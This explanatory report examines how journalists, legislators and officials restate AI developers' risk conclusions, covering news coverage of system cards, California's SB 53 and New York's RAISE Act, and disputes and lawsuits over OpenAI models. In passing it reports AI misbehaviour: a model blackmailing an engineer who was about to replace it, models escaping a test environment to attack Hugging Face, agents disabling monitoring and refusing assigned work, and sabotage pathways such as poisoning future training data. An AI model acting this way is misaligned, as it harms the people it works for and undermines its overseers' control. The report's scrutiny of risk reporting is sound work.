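Anthropic is concerned with tampering that raises the risk of serious harm later, and its eight pathways include poisoning the training data of future models and undermining decisions within major governments. SiliconANGLE reported the tampering but left out the later harm that makes it a catastrophic risk.

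SiliconANGLE also took "low" to mean the chance of such tampering. Anthropic was rating expected catastrophic harm, which it considers low even though it has already seen its models misbehave. A reader of SiliconANGLE would instead conclude that misbehaviour is rare and wouldn't matter much.

Anthropic's labels may have contributed to the mistake. "Model 1" and "Model 2" are two unreleased AI systems in the report, a "threat model" is a scenario for harm, and CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds for weapons. Someone writing quickly could mix up the numbers. More descriptive names would help, such as "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which Anthropic already uses.

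Three days later, the security trade publication SC Media ran a one-minute brief based on the SiliconANGLE article. The brief, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), repeats the mistake about the threat models and two other mistakes.

| Subject | Anthropic | SiliconANGLE | SC Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering by a misaligned model | Autonomy Threat Model 1, with possible catastrophic harm | Threat Model 2, a smaller hazard | Threat Model 2, a smaller hazard |
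| When Anthropic disclosed three cyber incidents | 30 July | June | June |
| Faster AI research | Low risk, with less confidence than before | "Not believed to be a risk" | No "perceived risk" |

SiliconANGLE wrongly wrote "June" in its new article, although it linked to its own earlier story about the incidents, from 31 July. SC Media repeated the error, which makes the copying easy to see.

The third mistake, reporting a low risk as no risk, also changes the meaning of "low". Anthropic said that the speed-up had not reached the company's threshold and that the risk was low, but SiliconANGLE reported that there was no risk. A low risk of catastrophe can justify safeguards that would be unnecessary if there were no risk.

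SC Media added a mistake by writing that the report "introduces" the two categories. Its headline reduces the change to "internal system tampering" and omits catastrophe. A security manager who read only the brief might reasonably class the news with ordinary problems such as misuse of staff accounts.

SC Media credited SiliconANGLE in its first sentence and linked to the article, so a careful reader could trace the claims. But someone who found the same description in both articles might mistake the repetition for confirmation, when the two count as only one piece of evidence about Anthropic's report. By 17 August the report had been public for three days, and anyone could have found the error by checking its table of contents.

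### Time and "can't rule it out"

A journalist can also report a hedged determination well. In May 2025, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the level of weapons capability that required stronger protections. Perrigo's exclusive on the decision for Time was headlined *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The headline matches the determination closely because it describes what the company did and makes no claim about what the model can do.

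The article's first sentence is stronger. It says that, according to Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, the newest AI models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or cause a pandemic. "Might" is a fair everyday paraphrase of "cannot rule out", but it turns a statement about gaps in the evidence into one about the models. Perrigo explains the difference a few paragraphs later, where Kaplan says the company isn't claiming to know that Opus 4 is risky, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would miss it.

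Perrigo interviewed Kaplan before the release, while Anthropic was still finalising its protections. This early access helped readers, because Kaplan explained in ordinary language why uncertainty alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. The access also made the company's account the main one. Kaplan is the only person Perrigo quotes by name, and he describes the model's performance in the uplift trials as "significantly greater" than that of internet search and earlier models.

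Perrigo gives no scores from those trials. His readers couldn't learn that the result was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, or that every plan had a critical failure. An independent expert with the card might have raised both points. Perrigo did tell readers that Anthropic's policy was voluntary, that the company judged its own compliance, and that the only outside penalty for breaking the policy was possible damage to the company's reputation.

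The Stack, an IT news site, read the same card much more sceptically. It said a close reading suggested that the risks "remain low", and hinted that such warnings might be useful marketing. It also quoted Anthropic's finding, which Perrigo had left out, that both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

But "low" was The Stack's word. It based this partly on Anthropic's statement that the models were far from speeding up computational work on pathogens. That statement covers one kind of task, so it doesn't override Anthropic's conclusion that it couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Time's opening made the uncertain result sound more alarming than it was, and The Stack made it sound more settled.

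### "Heinous crimes" and "very low but not negligible"

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The headline in Axios was *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*.

Anthropic was rating the risk of harm from actions a model takes largely by itself, while the "heinous crimes" in the headline were cases in which the model helped a person with bad intentions. Axios explains this distinction in the article, but people who saw only the headline would have thought that misuse was the report's main subject. They also would not have learned how large Anthropic thought the sabotage risk was.

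The finding was narrow. In tests where they operated a computer through its graphical interface, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons and other serious crimes "in small ways". Other outlets treated that qualifier differently.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported such efforts "in small ways" in certain tests |
| Axios, article | Quotes the phrase in full |
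| NDTV, headline | "Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception" |
| NDTV, AI-generated summary | "The AI assisted in chemical weapon development" |
| SOFX, headline | "AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing" |

The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes "in small ways" in the body of *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, but leaves the phrase out of the headline. Readers could take the headline to mean anything from helping with a form to solving a difficult technical problem, or even that someone had developed a weapon. The headline of *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), from the military news site SOFX, at least mentions that this happened in a test.

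There is no evidence that SOFX copied NDTV. Headline writers with little space can independently cut the same phrase, and a hedge such as "in small ways" is an obvious one to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it.

Outlets that described the incident accurately didn't always report the rating accurately. NDTV quoted "very low but not negligible" exactly, while Axios dropped the "very". Axios better explained the argument behind the rating, reporting that much of Anthropic's confidence came from Opus 4.6's similarity to earlier, widely used models, and that a large jump in capability could undermine that confidence.

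Neither outlet reported that Anthropic had written the report because it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its AI research thresholds. This was arguably the more important news about future models, since tests were providing less and less reassurance. But it involved no crime or victim, and would have taken several paragraphs to explain.

### The blackmail test

The best-known result in the Opus 4 card came from a test in which the model read fictional emails showing that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair. NDTV reports that the model threatened to expose him in 84% of runs, even when the testers described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

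Anthropic concluded of this and other misaligned behaviour that "we don't believe that these concerns constitute a major new risk". It cited the model's lack of consistent misaligned tendencies and its poor ability to act on them. The Stack printed this conclusion alongside the blackmail story and added that the behaviour emerged only after targeted prompting. Nine months later, NDTV retold the story in its article on Opus 4.6, under the subheading "Claude Blackmails Engineer". The retelling left out Anthropic's conclusion and gave no information about whether the newer model would do the same.

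The story is worth reporting because it shows that a model could choose a seriously harmful action without being asked to. But the 84% figure is easy to misread as meaning that the model usually blackmails people. It is the rate in a scenario that testers constructed, and the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such a scenario occurs. If one conversation in ten million resembled the test, and the model behaved the same way, there would be 84 blackmail attempts in every billion conversations. That is a very low rate, but it could still matter for a product with many users.

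Developers make this imbalance worse. In the Opus 4 card, the anecdote has characters, a motive and a percentage, while the conclusion uses the undefined phrase "major new risk". A reporter choosing between them will naturally pick the anecdote, which is also more precise. If Anthropic had attached a range to its conclusion, journalists would have had a number to print beside the 84%.

### Short summaries of long documents

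Most reporters have other stories to finish, so they depend heavily on the executive summary. The August report is 186 pages long and would take more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. SiliconANGLE had published its article by 7:31 that evening, New York time. Mowshowitz, who regularly writes long commentaries on such documents, found this one hard to get through and apologised in advance for any misinterpretations.

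On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". A journalist who relied on the original summary would have reported the change to "low" almost two months before Anthropic made it. Anthropic recorded the correction in the card's changelog, but a reader of an earlier news story would have had little reason to look there.

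Same-day coverage can go beyond the summary. Benzinga reported that AI agents had refused parts of an assigned task for three days before anyone noticed. It also reported that the written reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had accidentally affected their training rewards in an estimated 2.7% of episodes, a figure Anthropic considered a lower bound. It described Anthropic's position on known weapons particularly well, saying the company was "acting as though" its models had crossed the threshold.

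Benzinga cited a new report on alignment research as the source for these lapses. Mowshowitz finds the same subjects in section 5 of the risk report, so Benzinga seems to have mistaken part of that report for a separate document. The error is fairly harmless because the facts are right and still come from Anthropic.

A few articles about one company can show how these mistakes happen, but not how common they are. To measure that, researchers would need to compare a systematic sample of articles with the original documents. They could also show some readers a headline and others the developer's full sentence, then ask both groups how likely they think a catastrophe is. Earlier experiments tested the verbal probabilities in climate reports in a similar way.

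### Looking for the news in section 4

The Next Web accepted that the changed rating and Model 2 mattered, but argued that the most serious disclosure was the eleven-month classifier gap. Anthropic described that gap in section 4, on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web said that Axios and most other outlets had led with the misalignment rating. This is only partly true of Axios, whose headline begins with rising risks but whose first sentence is about Model 2.

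The Next Web's reporter picked up a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors' vendors, for example testing the models for weaknesses. The gap is much easier to assess once readers know who could have used it and how.

The Next Web had good reasons for its choice. The rating changed from one undefined word to another, and Anthropic thought the old word might still be justified. The classifier gap was a specific failure with dates, a cause and a known number of people with access. It also led Anthropic to revise a conclusion it had published in February.

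The strongest argument for leading with the rating instead is that it covers the most severe harms from all of Anthropic's models, including those in use now. Anthropic had already closed the classifier gap and found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed. Readers who want to know about current danger would learn more from the rating, if the article explained what it measured.

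The headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, could also mislead on its own. The figure includes every unfiltered exchange, whatever its topic, so it doesn't show how many involved biology. The article addresses this by reporting how many transcripts Anthropic's later scan flagged and where they came from.

Even a careful account can confuse readers about the direction of a change. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic "downgrades" its February safety verdict, and the security blogger at ai.rud.is called the same revision a "downgrade". Both meant that Anthropic now thinks the situation in February was less safe than it had first judged. The risk rating rose from "very low but not negligible" to "low", but a reader who saw only that a risk assessment had been downgraded could easily conclude that the risk had fallen.

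## How lawmakers and officials use the conclusions

Since January 2026, California has been able to penalize a large AI developer up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, including one in a system card. But developers still choose the thresholds and risk criteria they use, so much of the law's force depends on their own wording. In the main disputes of 2026, officials relied more on incidents than on that wording.

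### California's rules for published conclusions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which have to:

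- publish a safety framework and follow it, including a description of how they define and assess capability thresholds
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their framework

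Under SB 53, a system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report. The law requires only summaries, so a developer can comply without publishing the scores behind a conclusion or explaining how it combined them.

The ban on misleading statements exempts anything a developer said in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added this exemption and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

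SB 53 defines a catastrophe more broadly than developers do. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if a model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. OpenAI's framework defines "severe" harm as harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer could therefore correctly conclude that its safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm, as it defines the term, while its model still poses a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. SB 53 counts only risks that are "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't define either word in terms of probability.

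### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same wording, including the ban and the exemption. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
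|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" thresholds and safeguards | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
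| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to write detailed rules | Narrow | Broad |

The last row could have the most effect on how developers word their risk conclusions. New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the law, so it might be able to require developers to define words like "low". SB 53 gives California's agencies no such general power.

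Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets for a federal challenge because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which its chairs describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as voluntary.

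Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also commit to writing down how much risk they will accept, as "systemic risk acceptance criteria", and to using those criteria to decide whether to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues found that every company did poorly at specifying its acceptable risk in 2025. But developers choose their own criteria, and lenient criteria could make almost any model acceptable.

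In one respect, the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should use at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can show that a risk is "conclusively ruled out". A developer that concedes a less advanced test cannot rule out the danger will therefore find it hard to justify using that test. But the rule concerns the quality of the methods, so a developer that uses the best available ones can still release a model after an inconclusive result.

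### Precise claims or safer hedges

Legal liability gives developers reasons to write both more precisely and more vaguely. The reason for precision is that a literally true statement can still be "misleading". Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", could cause legal trouble because the company's private estimate was only just below 2. METR's suggestion of "roughly 2" would be easier to defend.

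The good-faith exemption also favours developers who keep records. If a company fixed its cut-off before a trial, published the range of results and explained its decision, it could show that its conclusion was reasonable even if it later proved wrong.

A vague claim is much easier to defend than a precise one. A prosecutor would struggle to disprove "no indication", or to prove that a risk wasn't "very low" when the developer never defined the term. The duty to follow a framework also makes vague wording safer for developers. If a company promises stronger safeguards whenever an uplift ratio exceeds 2.8, anyone can check whether it broke that promise. It has more room to argue if it only promises them for "meaningful" uplift.

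*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk discourages companies from talking about that risk at all. This worry is more convincing for interviews and blog posts than for system cards, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Developers could still keep those summaries short and omit the optional detail that makes a good card useful.

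The laws probably encourage hedging more than precision for now, because hedging takes no further work. The $1 million penalty is also small, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so legal costs and bad publicity are likely to matter more. Regulators could encourage precision by treating an undefined risk rating as potentially misleading, or by accepting a published range as good evidence of good faith.

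### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest dispute over a card's wording began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The framework calls for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, when cyber risk is High. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

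OpenAI answered that the framework requires these safeguards only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

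The dispute also depends on a test result. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about cyber ability and autonomy in opposite ways. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* card, it treated the model as High for cyber even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level, but it left out the extra safeguards because autonomy had not been demonstrated. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as stronger evidence against autonomy, but OpenAI would need to explain it. If it had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, the safeguards might have been required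 even on its own reading of the framework.

Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing new to publish if the sentence in the card only explained what the framework had always meant. If the sentence added a condition, OpenAI would have had to publish the change, and it might still have violated the version in force on release day.

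The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so there is an allegation and a denial but no official finding for either side. The episode shows how SB 53 can turn a loose phrase in a voluntary policy into a legal question. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers the law undemanding because a company may adopt any plan it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

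Some of the card's caution was lost almost immediately. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to hit the High category for cyber. In the card, OpenAI said only that it was treating the model as High.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments had narrowed some of the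 definitions to incidents that result in actual harm.

California still sued OpenAI on 16 November, under other laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules in its caption. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The complaint's introduction focuses on these assurances and the attack, and does not address whether OpenAI had put any model at the right capability level.

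Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times that amount. The lawsuit's total penalty could still be much larger, depending on whether the court counts a misleading statement once or once for every person it misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, a remedy that SB 53 does not provide.

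OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026) that since the Hugging Face hack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it. He cites its report that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it had appropriate safeguards. Lawyers at other companies could conclude that publishing candid warnings is dangerous.

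But disclosing too little also created a problem for OpenAI. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of them. Publishing the full number with a clear definition of an incident would probably have been safer for the company than letting investigators reveal it.

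### How official documents restate the conclusions

Official reports and statutes seem to preserve developers' hedges better than documents that officials write to accuse a company. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, states that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This fairly restates what Anthropic concluded about Claude Opus 4.

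The restatement loses some detail. It probably also covers OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent, which the company had worded differently, saying it lacked "definitive evidence" of such help. A minister who read only the summary would learn that several companies were uncertain, but not how close each had come to finding the capability or how thoroughly it had tested for it.

California's legislators were similarly careful in SB 53. They wrote that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that pose catastrophic risks, but did not claim that any current model has them. They also found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across all developers.

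The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states were less careful in a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They quoted OpenAI's explanation that it had run the test "without production classifiers" that stop high-risk cyber activity, then repeated a commentator's summary of this as, in essence, "no guardrails". That summary suggests that the test had no protections at all, but OpenAI's phrase describes only one missing layer.

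The letter also describes the risk inconsistently. Near the beginning, the attorneys general write that OpenAI's failure to ensure safety "poses an imminent risk of substantial harm", but later they write that its products "may pose" such a risk. The letter draws on news reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's post about the incident, and neither statement comes from a developer's risk rating.

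These examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense because experts advising governments have a reason to preserve uncertainty, while lawyers preparing a case benefit from the strongest reading they can defend.

The letter also shows how officials can go wrong when they respond to an incident without considering how developers reach their conclusions. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that push models towards advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. Tighter containment was clearly necessary, but a long halt would have deprived OpenAI of the kind of evidence it used a month later to determine that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber.

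### Testing by governments

Officials can avoid relying on a developer's summary by testing the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute does this by agreement with developers, though it has no power to block a release. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. This gave officials direct evidence of what the model could do, so they didn't have to infer it from OpenAI's statement that the model "meets the threshold".

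Government testers still have to choose a task, bring out the model's full ability and decide what the result means. They may know more about real attackers than a company does, and they have no product to sell. But they depend on developers for access, and they can publish their findings late, as the institute did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

California's approach gives officials less direct evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law provides for incident reports, confidential risk summaries and whistleblower protections, but gives no state agency the power to test a model. Officials can therefore check whether a developer's documents are consistent far more easily than whether its conclusions are true. The Carnegie report that sets out this approach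 acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Thirty days would allow far more testing than the ten working days METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't know which tests officials run or what result would lead them to object.

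### Whose verdict led to the June order?

The federal government's most drastic known decision about a model in 2026 doesn't appear to follow from the developer's risk conclusion. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for broader use on 9 June. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*, Anthropic said three days later that the US government had cited national security for an export-control order. Anthropic withdrew both models under the order, and the government let it restore them on 1 July.

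Nothing in Anthropic's card required a withdrawal. The company had determined that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than before, and it had no cyber threshold. Officials must have relied on their own assessment, weighed the same evidence differently, or applied a different standard. Export controls concern who may receive a technology, so officials could act without deciding whether a model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

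The worrying results that Anthropic published alongside its verdict may still have influenced officials. So may its announcement, a week before the launch, that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would get access to the earlier Mythos Preview through its defensive cybersecurity programme. The mention of national security doesn't show whether they had read the card, tested the models or received intelligence from elsewhere.

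Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI had placed the GPT-5.6 models below the Critical level for cyber, so officials again wanted more caution than the company's own conclusion required. The two cases suggest that federal officials don't simply defer to developers' conclusions, but the cases show little about what officials use instead.

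### What officials read

Public documents show what officials cite, but they don't reliably show what officials read or how well they understand it. An official may study a whole system card without mentioning it, or quote one sentence from a briefing. The research on how people interpret words like "unlikely" in climate reports tested volunteers, so it can't show whether a minister or a legislator's adviser would interpret "low" more accurately than volunteers would.

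Some officials have tried and failed to get information beyond the summaries. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages describing selected incidents, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In Britain, Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee the material missing from METR's report on the pace of its research.

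Other officials see documents that the public can't. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and SB 53 exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must report each year to the legislature and governor on critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require the office to report whether it found the developers' risk assessments convincing.
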